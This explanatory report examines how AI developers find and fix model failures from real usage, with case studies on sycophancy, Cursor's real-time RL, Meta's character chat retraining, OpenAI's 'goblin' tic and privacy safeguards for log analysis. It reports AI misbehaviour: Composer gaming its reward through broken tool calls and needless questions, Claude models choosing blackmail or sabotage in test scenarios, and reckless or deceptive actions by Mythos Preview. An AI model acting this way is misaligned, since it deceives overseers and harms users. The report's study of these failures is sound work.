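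Anthropic tested the new model on real guidance conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. People had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes it harder for the model to answer frankly. Anthropic had previously used the same kind of stress test on conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm.

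In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview improved too, and both models did better on guidance in general, although the new scenarios were all about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

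The stress test, unlike OpenAI's replay forecasts, uses only conversations that had already gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also cautions that many things change between models. It had no comparison model trained without the new scenarios, so it can't say how much of the improvement those scenarios caused. The gains outside relationships could mean that the effect of the scenarios carried over to other topics, or that some other change made the new models less sycophantic in general.

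### How Pioneer Agent repairs logged failures

Comparisons of this kind take less time with small models. *Pioneer Agent* mainly corrects recorded replies, and it works on models that take two to thirty minutes to train. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs the whole procedure. In one trial, the model being corrected sorted requests into 30 types, such as asking for a translation or checking on a flight. The requests came from a public benchmark, not from customers, but the system recorded and judged them as it would in a real deployment.

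Each record contains the request, the model's answer, a verdict, the correct answer and the reason for the verdict. A human verdict overrides an automatic one. The model answered 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly, which left 453 failures.

The agent grouped these failures by cause and found that the model mistook requests to change the language for requests for a translation, and vice versa. The model also misread 40 questions about flights, 39 of them as questions about the time, apparently because they began with "how long".

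For each group of failures that training can fix, the agent writes a probe set of new inputs aimed at the suspected cause. If the model confuses two labels, the agent writes probes near the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to cause the failures, the agent takes inputs the model handled well and lengthens them until the model starts to fail. Probes that the model gets wrong also become training material.

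Corrected failures make up about half of a typical training set. Roughly 30% are hard negatives, inputs that resemble a failed one but have a different right answer. Without them, a model that learns to connect "how long" with flights might treat every "how long" question as one about flights. If the model was fine-tuned before, the agent also includes some of that older data to limit forgetting. The request sorter's new training set had 1,254 examples.

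The agent then trains the original base model on this set, instead of further training the version in use. A new version's behaviour therefore depends on one dataset, and the agent can undo a bad change by going back to the previous dataset. Retraining from the base model each time would be much less practical with a very large model. Finally, the agent tests the new version on the logged failures and on a sample of requests that the old version got right. It allows at most two new errors in that sample, and it repeats the check on the previous round's tests.

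After retraining, the sorter got 450 of the 453 requests it had previously got wrong right, along with 197 of 198 it had already got right. One of the three remaining errors was a labelling mistake in the benchmark, which marked "tell me about today weather" as a question about a replacement card. The agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, but accuracy on the old failures dropped from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the earlier version. The run took an hour and cost about $3.50.

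*Pioneer Agent* reports this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The old model got 84.9% of all 2,999 requests right, while the new model fixed 99.3% of the old model's 453 failures. Those failures had also supplied training examples, so the result mostly shows that the model could learn corrections it had seen in training. It doesn't show how well the new model would sort requests from new users.

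In a second trial, a model that picks out names in text often reported names that weren't there, with 11,367 false positives and 1,890 misses. The agent built its training set around passages with no names, and F1, a score that penalises both kinds of error, rose from 0.345 to 0.810. But the agent had also switched to a larger model and set it to report only names it scored at 0.99 or higher, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the new data.

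A better comparison used 572 maths problems outside the training set, some deliberately corrupted. Every method received perfect corrections, so only the choice of examples differed.

| Training data | All problems | Corrupted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| All logged examples, 40% of them harmful | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Logged examples plus random clean ones | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
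| Clean benchmark examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| The agent's selection | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

The agent beat clean benchmark examples by about six problems, which could easily be luck, and did slightly worse on the corrupted ones, so this is weak evidence for diagnosing failures. The evidence for discarding some failures is fairly good. In one corrupted problem, "bought" had become "didn't buy" while the recorded answer still assumed a purchase. The agent excluded such cases and kept those with harmless flaws, such as typing errors. Training on everything scored almost eight points lower. Companies' logs contain similarly misleading cases, including questions with false premises and users who insist on a wrong answer.

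### A controlled test of diagnosed data

A larger experiment tested whether data chosen by diagnosing a model's failures works better than untargeted data from the same source. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) at Baidu studied a model still in pre-training, the stage before post-training. They drew the failures from maths benchmarks rather than from users. They used reweighting and trained two models that differed only in how part of the data was sampled.

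They began by labelling 9,304 maths problems with the operations needed to solve them, such as arithmetic, counting or keeping track of several constraints. For an operation u and a companion operation o, they calculated the relative change in accuracy:

Δ(u; o) = (Acc(u, o) − Acc(u)) / Acc(u)

Here Acc(u) is the accuracy on all problems that involve u, and Acc(u, o) is the accuracy on those that involve both u and o. The model solved 74% of problems that needed only arithmetic and 49.1% of all problems that involved arithmetic. When a problem involved both arithmetic and tracking constraints, accuracy fell to about 24%, a relative drop of 51.3% from the 49.1% figure. Needing to recall a fact as well as do arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 6.8%. A developer who knew only that the model was bad at maths might have trained it on more sums, which would not have addressed its difficulty in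 combining arithmetic with constraint tracking.

Li and colleagues then gave every combination of up to three operations a weakness score. The score adds the combination's excess error rate, the drop in accuracy from pairing two operations, and any further drop from adding a third, and it gives less weight to combinations with few problems. They set each training example's chance of selection by the score of the combination it exercised, and they let no example appear more than twice.

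Both runs started from the same model and trained it on another 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including 10 billion from a 15-billion-token pool of synthetic maths. One run drew on the pool without targeting, and the other used the weakness scores to select from it. In the results below, AIME is a difficult American school competition, and GSM8K is a set of much easier word problems.

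| Test | Before | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, within 128 attempts | 6.67% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2026, within 128 attempts | 0% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.73% |
| MATH500, within 128 attempts | 76.0% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| MATH, standard test | 41.9% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| GSM8K | 69.7% | 69.9% | 68.6% |

With 128 attempts at each problem, the targeted model solved eight of the 30 AIME problems in each year, compared with two for the untargeted model. A difference that large in both years is unlikely to be chance. But a user normally gets one reply, and with one attempt the targeted model solved fewer than 1% of the 2025 problems. Scores on the standard tests barely changed, and the GSM8K score fell slightly. On the ten combinations of three operations with the highest weakness scores, accuracy on the standard tests rose by an average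 of only 0.19 percentage points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model had begun to find valid solutions but did not yet favor them. Later reinforcement learning might build on that, since it can only reward solutions that the model sometimes produces. The experiment suggests that diagnosis helps, but mostly on a measure where users wouldn't notice the improvement. It also ran each condition only once and didn't test a simpler way of targeting problems, such as picking the hardest ones, so some of the benefit may not have come from the detailed diagnosis.

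Li and colleagues' other case shows why it's important to diagnose a failure before changing the data. After an earlier round of training, the model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, fell from 47 to 25. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, which made the automatic scorer reject the reply. The training code had ignored the model's predictions of the marker that ends a text, so the model never learned when to stop. The lower score made the model look worse at reasoning, but adding reasoning examples would not have addressed the cause. The researchers corrected the code without changing the data, and the score rose to 66.

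### Do patches leave related failures behind?

In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to relying on observed failures at all. They argue that a developer who waits for failures and patches each one will miss related failures that haven't been observed yet. Their example is a self-driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023. They infer that its maker patched this scenario, because they know of no later reports of fire-truck crashes. In 2025, the system failed to respond properly to a parked school bus with its lights on. In both cases, the system should have stopped for a public service vehicle in the road with people likely to be nearby.

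The example is weaker than it looks, because an absence of reports doesn't prove that anyone made a patch. Chang and colleagues also cite news stories about two different Tesla systems. The first story is about Autopilot, while the second is about a car running Full Self-Driving that knocked down child-sized dummies.

Their main argument is mathematical. Suppose a model has M undiscovered failures, equally common, which fall into K groups of equal size. Each round brings up one of the M scenarios at random, and a patch for a single failure works with probability p_R. When s failures remain, the chance of finding and fixing one in a given round is p_R s/M, so the average wait is M/(p_R s) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives the expected number of rounds to fix everything:

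T_R = (M/p_R)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

If the developer instead tries to fix the whole group whenever one of its members appears, and succeeds with probability p_P, the same reasoning gives:

T_P = (K/p_P)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Suppose a model has 1,000 failures in 50 groups. Patching the failures one at a time would take about 8,300 rounds if each patch works 90% of the time, while fixing them by group would take about 750 rounds, even if each fix works only 30% of the time. With single patches, the last failure alone would take about 1,100 rounds, because by then nearly every round turns up a failure that the developer has already fixed.

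Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. One is that a successful group fix removes every failure in the group, including unseen ones, which is what the two sides dispute. Another is that all failures are equally common. In real use, the common ones appear early and reach the most people, so patching them can prevent most bad replies long before the developer finds the last rare failure. This is less reassuring for cars, where one rare failure may kill someone.

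Chang and colleagues accept that patching makes sense for urgent incidents, for tasks with a short and known list of possible errors, and for failures that share no common cause. Otherwise, they want developers to start from written requirements, such as a driving handbook, and use each failure to find which requirement the system handles badly. They haven't built such a system, and they list six open problems in building one.

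Correcting replies one at a time is close to the practice they criticise. Anthropic's relationship scenarios already cover a group of cases, since they reproduce ways of applying pressure rather than particular quarrels, and the grader works from written principles. But the patterns came from what users had done. If nobody in the logs had pressed Claude by threatening to end the friendship, the scenarios might not have included that tactic.

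### How far a lesson carries

Researchers can test whether training on part of a group fixes the rest. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with simulated scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers used replies that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

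However, training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the developer loses a test that revealed the problem, while the wider problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

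Training on quite different material worked better. The researchers generated conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself has no goal to protect and no harmful action to take. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

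A model's earlier training can also change what it learns from an example. In a small experiment, Anthropic taught models different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained them on identical data about those preferences. The models then showed different values in areas such as art and transport. Examples of Claude refusing to call a user's boyfriend heartless could likewise teach it to be fair to people who aren't present, or just to disagree with users.

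There is also evidence that narrow fixes can generalise. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents proposed training methods to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Its best solution used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

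The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different ranges of misbehaviour. The unseen benchmarks in the August experiment mostly measured the same named failure, so a fix for deception carried over to other tests of deception. The audit in Kutasov and colleagues' study covered misbehaviour much more broadly, and a fix for a few harmful schemes did not generalise that far. Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and found four other kinds of failure in models from several developers, such as altering records and hiding a change to code. The August experiment is also limited because some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and because the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

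Kutasov and colleagues still recommend direct training for narrow problems, such as one particular way of getting past a model's safeguards. But it can be hard to tell whether a problem is narrow. A model that invents a refund rule might do so only in conversations about shopping, or it might tend to invent rules in general. A developer can find out by training only on conversations about shopping and testing on ones about visas, warranties and library fines.

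## How long it takes from observed failure to released fix

The time from a failure's first appearance in use to the release of a model without it has seven parts:

T = evidence + detection + diagnosis + data building + training + testing + release

The evidence stage lasts until the log contains some sign that a reply went wrong, and the detection stage lasts until a person or a classifier notices that sign. The release stage includes any wait for the next scheduled version. Some stages can overlap, which shortens the total time, but a failed test adds time by sending the work back to an earlier stage.

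In the case of the invented refund rule, the customer complained three weeks later, so the evidence took 21 days to arrive. If detection then took 4 days, diagnosis 2, data building 3, training 1, testing 7 and release 10, the total would be 48 days. Doubling the speed of training would save half a day, while a judge model that checked every reply against the shop's policy page the same day would save about three weeks.

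Companies more often publish the interval between versions than the time from observed failure to released fix. If a developer released a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours, and each one made a failure 1% less common, halving the failure rate would take 69 checkpoints, or about two weeks. If the training reward doesn't penalise a failure, that failure may never go away, however often the developer releases new checkpoints.

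### Cursor's five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor can therefore release several checkpoints in a day. The editor records what people do after each response, such as whether they keep an edit. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

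Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, who may give vague instructions or change their mind. Training on real interactions avoids having to simulate the user.

The five-hour cycle also keeps the data fresh. Reinforcement learning works best when the replies it scores come from the same version of the model that is being trained, which researchers call on-policy training. Otherwise, training may target a habit the model has already lost and miss one it has just picked up. User reactions are a noisy reward even when they are fresh, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress. They expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

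In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these changes are relative, users who used to send 100 dissatisfied follow-ups would now send about 97. The results suggest that the loop works, but they don't show that Composer improves by 2% or 3% every five hours, because Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how many checkpoints the gains took.

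### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. One was that Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task scores −0.4 points on average, while making a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

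The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty by writing no code, because part of the reward depended on the code it wrote. It began asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. A good question is often what the user needs, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

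Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real people are using the model. In a simulation, cheating earns a higher score, whereas users who want their code to work will object. The researchers write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is true only if the users' objections affect the reward. When Cursor was discarding the broken calls, it also discarded evidence of any annoyance they caused, and it found the excess of questions through monitoring. For both fixes, people also had to notice the problem, find its cause and rewrite the reward. Jackson and colleagues give no dates for this work, and a five-hour training cycle doesn't make it any faster. With that cycle, a faulty reward can change the model nearly five times a day until someone corrects it.

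Cursor's later announcements contain no new figures for the loop. *Introducing Composer 2.5* is mostly about synthetic tasks and describes more reward gaming. The model was trained on 25 times as many of these tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, the model has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the missing code.

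Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by July 2026, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5. The two companies had trained this larger model partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Cursor admits in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its own code accidentally entered the training data, giving the model an advantage on CursorBench. Because CursorBench is also one of the checks on each five-hour Composer checkpoint, a similar leak into Composer's training could hide a decline in quality.

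### Meta's monthly cycle

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer record of repeated retraining, covering 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven between January and July 2024 and launched the product publicly on 29 July. It deployed the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025, an average of 30 to 39 days apart, depending on when in those months the first and last deployments took place.

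Each of Meta's cycles has many more steps than Cursor's. Meta filters the chats for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, and sends a selection to trained annotators, who choose between replies and rewrite bad ones. It uses their judgements to train reward models, then fine-tunes the chat model and applies reinforcement learning. The final test takes up one week of the five-week interval, typically with 10% of users on the new model and 10% on the old one.

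The tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged across users, and depth is how much active users used the product. Seven of the eight deployed models raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception, leaving breadth almost unchanged and lowering depth by 2.9%. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' chats, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal chats. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model too far towards replies that one reward model scored highly. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions did better. Version 12 also used far too many emojis, which Meta reduced over the same three versions by changing the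 annotators' guidelines and the mix of data. At five weeks per version, that repair took between one and four months.

Other repairs have no reported dates. For example, the model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Meta built training examples from these failures and corrected a reward model that favoured English. Nie and colleagues report that the failure rate on a set of hard cases dropped from 75% to 1.5%, but they don't report how long the repair took.

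They provide better evidence than Cursor that fresh data matters. They trained the same model once on prompts from the latest version's chats and once on prompts from earlier versions' chats. In an A/B test, the model trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch of annotated chats, but in only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, dated 18 October (guessing would get 50%).

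Nie and colleagues also report that instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. The second figure is version 7's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check. Meta finished that version before the public launch, so the eight months of retraining on public chats did not contribute to the increase. The Llama model that version 7 started from scored 87.5%, so training it for social chat lowered the score a little. A more relevant measure is how often the model broke its character's instructions, which a judge model rated at 26.6% for version 2 and 5.8% for version 8, the first version after the launch. On a broader set of tests, the rate fell from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

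### Is more engagement a fix?

Judging replies by engagement serves the company better than the user. Someone who gets good advice from a character and leaves to meet a friend counts as less engaged than someone who keeps chatting until two in the morning. A character that encouraged emotional reliance, which OpenAI treats as a failure, could score very well on both of Meta's measures.

Meta trained on both engagement and annotators' choices. The annotators' choices were the main reward, but they were choosing the more engaging reply. The company also tracked needless refusals, which fell from over 20% to under 5% on users' prompts. Nie and colleagues count a rise in positive sentiment, from about 45% of replies to 60%, as an improvement, but it could also reflect flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days. The results include no measure of whether people were better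 off after talking to the characters, and a one-week test could not have detected a slow harm.

### What the dates in Anthropic's study allow

Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which used synthetic scenarios to reduce sycophancy about relationships, seems to have a complete set of dates. The conversations came from March and April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates the release of one of the two improved models to 16 April. Counting from 1 March, the time from the first conversation in the sample to a released model would be at most 46 days.

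This calculation assumes that Anthropic based the training scenarios on patterns in the published sample, which is doubtful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the other improved model, staff were already using an early version on 24 February, before the first conversation in the sample. Anthropic may have added the scenarios to a later version, or built them from older conversations and used the March and April sample to produce figures for publication. Some of the April conversations may have taken place after the release of Opus 4.7.

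The failure was older than the sample. Anthropic used sycophantic conversations with earlier models as a test, but does not date them or say when staff first noticed the pattern. The dates are equally consistent with a loop of six weeks and one of six months or more.

### Other dated cases from 2026

The timing is clearer for a different failure, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested an early version for dangerous behaviour for 24 hours before giving staff wide access to it on 24 February. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most worrying behaviours emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless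 or deceptive behaviour. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, so the improvement took at most six weeks.

Some of this improvement may not be real, because the incidents were rare and staff had less time to encounter them in the final version than in all the earlier ones combined. Still, the case suggests how much time a developer can save by having its own staff use a model before release, since they can find failures while training is still under way.

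More diffuse failures have lasted longer. In one example from Anthropic, a staff member asked Mythos Preview whether the company's interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other, and found the answer only when the staff member told it to run a test. Anthropic writes that its models have had problems like this for months, with several employees working on these problems full time.

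OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete history of a small failure. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, but did not consider this alarming. In March 2026, after GPT-5.4 launched, the company investigated a bigger increase and found that 66.7% of the uses of "goblin" came from the 2.5% of replies written in an optional "Nerdy" personality.

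OpenAI then compared training replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the replies with creatures higher. The habit had also spread to replies written without the nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written replies as training examples. The company withdrew the personality in mid-March, which immediately reduced the mentions. It later removed the reward and filtered the training data.

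By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding agent, Codex. More than five months after the first measurement, the newest model still had the habit in its weights. For about four months the failure seemed too harmless to investigate, and then the fix missed the start of the next training run. These two things caused most of the delay, rather than the speed of training.

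OpenAI's default chat model gets updates more often. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the release of GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* dates its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, to March, about two months earlier. OpenAI found that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI doesn't say when users flagged these conversations, so the time from flag to improvement may have been two months or much longer.

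### Comparing the cases

| Case | Interval between versions | Time to fix a particular failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer | As little as 5 hours | Unknown for both kinds of reward gaming | Edits kept, follow-up messages |
| Meta, character chat | About 5 weeks | 1–4 months for excess emojis | Annotators' choices, user behaviour |
| Anthropic, sycophancy about relationships | Not established | Unknown; 46 days at most if the published sample was the source | Classifier on sampled conversations |
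| Anthropic, reckless actions by Mythos Preview | Not established | At most 6 weeks, with some remaining | Monitored use by staff |
| OpenAI, goblins | A few months | More than 5 months, and unfinished | Complaints, word counts |
| OpenAI, factual errors in Instant | About 2 months | Unknown; errors reduced, not removed | Flags from users |

The two columns of times measure different things, so Cursor's five hours can't be compared with OpenAI's five months. It would be fairer to compare the time OpenAI took to fix the goblin problem with the time Cursor took to stop Composer from asking too many questions, but nobody has published the Cursor figure.

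### Why some feedback allows a loop of hours

Cursor can train so often because users react soon after each edit, and each reaction can be matched to its edit. Jackson and colleagues say that most interactions are short, so feedback arrives within an hour. The reaction goes straight into the reward, so no one has to interpret a conversation or write a better answer. Of the seven parts, evidence is almost immediate, and detection, diagnosis and data building are automatic, as long as the failure makes users reject edits.

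A low volume of replies can also delay a fix, though rarely at the largest companies. Detecting that calculator hacking had halved would take about 134,000 replies from each model. A service that gives five million replies a day produces that many in 40 minutes, while a shop whose assistant gives 2,000 a day would need more than two months.

A diffuse failure can remain hidden even in a huge volume of data. An overused word such as "goblin" seems harmless in any one reply, and the problem becomes visible only when someone counts the word across many conversations. Sycophancy pleases the users it misleads, so their feedback makes bad replies look good. Someone has to suspect these problems, define them and decide what a good reply would look like, and faster computers do little to speed up those decisions.

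Meta had fast signals too. It could predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. But Nie and colleagues found that people tend to skip the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up would give long answers when it should ask a question. People also give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is saying something flattering. Meta used these predictions only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on slower human judgements. Cursor's reward, by contrast, encouraged too many questions. A company whose users react quickly can release new versions within hours, but it still has to find out which mistakes it would reinforce by training on those reactions.

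### Longer tasks delay the signal

Evidence of failures will arrive more slowly when agents work for hours without supervision. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours or less often, but to give clearer feedback because they will be judging finished work.

Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five hours, so if feedback arrives after one hour, most of it concerns the model still in use. If a task takes twelve hours, Cursor will have released two newer checkpoints before the user sees the result. It then has to train on data from an outdated model or release less often. Running more agents at once would produce more feedback, but the feedback would not arrive any sooner.

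Long tasks also make it harder to tell which action was at fault. Cursor describes an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, the company therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measured how it changed the model's next-word probabilities. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This corrects one step of a long task, but something must first identify the step and write the hint, which restores part of the diagnosis that users' reactions had made unnecessary.

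Many coding tasks are still short. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on one set of coding tests, Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, averaged 17.7 minutes. But developers are preparing for longer tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. A single attempt at such a problem can take longer than Composer's five-hour cycle.

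## What analysis and training can reveal about users

To find and fix failures faster, companies use models to analyze more conversations, and they retrain on more of them. Both practices can expose users' private information. The published results of an analysis might include a cluster description that mentions an illness only one user discussed. A model trained on conversations may also repeat a user's words to someone else months later.

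Leaks from a trained model are harder to catch than leaks from cluster descriptions. A company can check the descriptions before releasing them and delete any that expose someone, but it can't read everything a model might write. If the model has memorised a phone number, the company may find out only when someone happens to enter a prompt that makes the model reveal it.

### De-identification, minimum groups and differential privacy

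Suppose a 52-year-old vet in a small village tells a chatbot that she has Parkinson's disease and asks whether she must inform her clients.

De-identification removes a user's name, account number and other identifying details from the record, but it is hard to know how much to remove. A neighbour could recognise a 52-year-old vet with a particular illness even if the record doesn't name her village. But if the company also removes her age, job and illness, little is left to analyse.

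With a minimum group size, the company publishes a description only if it covers enough conversations, say 50. A reader who sees "questions about Parkinson's disease at work" then can't tell who asked. However, the rule doesn't control the wording, so the description could still mention that someone is a vet. The 50 conversations could also all come from one person, which is why Anthropic sets separate minimums for accounts and conversations in Clio, its clustering system.

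Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change the probability of any published result. Let M be an analysis that includes some random noise, x a set of conversations, and x′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for results that break the main limit, and it is zero in the examples here.

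Suppose the company counts conversations about Parkinson's disease at work, and the count is 61 with the vet's conversation and 60 without it. Someone who knew about the other 60 could work out from the exact count that hers was there. The company therefore adds random noise that makes each further step from the true count half as likely as the one before. A published count of 63 is two steps from 61 and three from 60, so it is twice as likely if her conversation is in the data. Her conversation changes the probability of any published count by at most a factor of two, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If a neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that she was in the data (odds of 1 to 9), the count could raise the odds to at most 2 to 9, or about 18%.

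The same calculation for other values of ε shows how much the protection varies:

| ε | Largest change in the probability of a result | Highest level a 10% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 10.4% |
| 0.69 | 2 times | 18% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% |
| 21 | 1.3 billion times | almost 100% |

The limit holds no matter how much the neighbour already knows, a guarantee that neither de-identification nor a minimum group size provides. But an ε of 21 makes the limit so loose that any real protection has to come from something else.

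### Clio's four layers

Anthropic used several practical safeguards instead of differential privacy, which it considered hard to apply to rich written descriptions. It counts information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

Clio has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
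2. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Anthropic tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. A judge model rated the text at each stage from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A 3, which Anthropic considers acceptable, means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations (roughly 500) scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries (roughly 75). Almost every cluster description scored 5, and none scored 3 or lower.

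This is a good result, but the sample of descriptions was probably small. In its cost estimate, Anthropic assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, which would give about 50 descriptions here. With no leaks found among 50 descriptions, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. The judge model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but Anthropic had made the private examples by adding fictional personal details to harmless descriptions. A name or address added this way may be easier to notice than an unusual combination of age, job and illness.

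Three of the four layers depend on a language model following instructions, so the same kind of mistake could pass through all three. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and says it audits the protections regularly.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the privacy of those investigations, which depends on restricting access.

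### Descriptions that quote users

Clio's descriptions paraphrase conversations. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested what happens when descriptions quote them instead. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted about 60% of them with canaries, invented strings such as fake email addresses that can be traced to one place. He then grouped the conversations by topic and described each group by quoting examples from it.

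Canaries (planted strings) appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. The risk to each person was much lower than this suggests, because only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked. But those 51 leaked in full. Descriptions made from keywords avoid this problem because they don't copy whole passages.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and used a filter to remove anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a canary. No canaries leaked, but this offers limited reassurance because the filter was designed to recognise them. It would not have removed "a vet with Parkinson's disease", and Mehta warns that such filters miss identifying descriptions.

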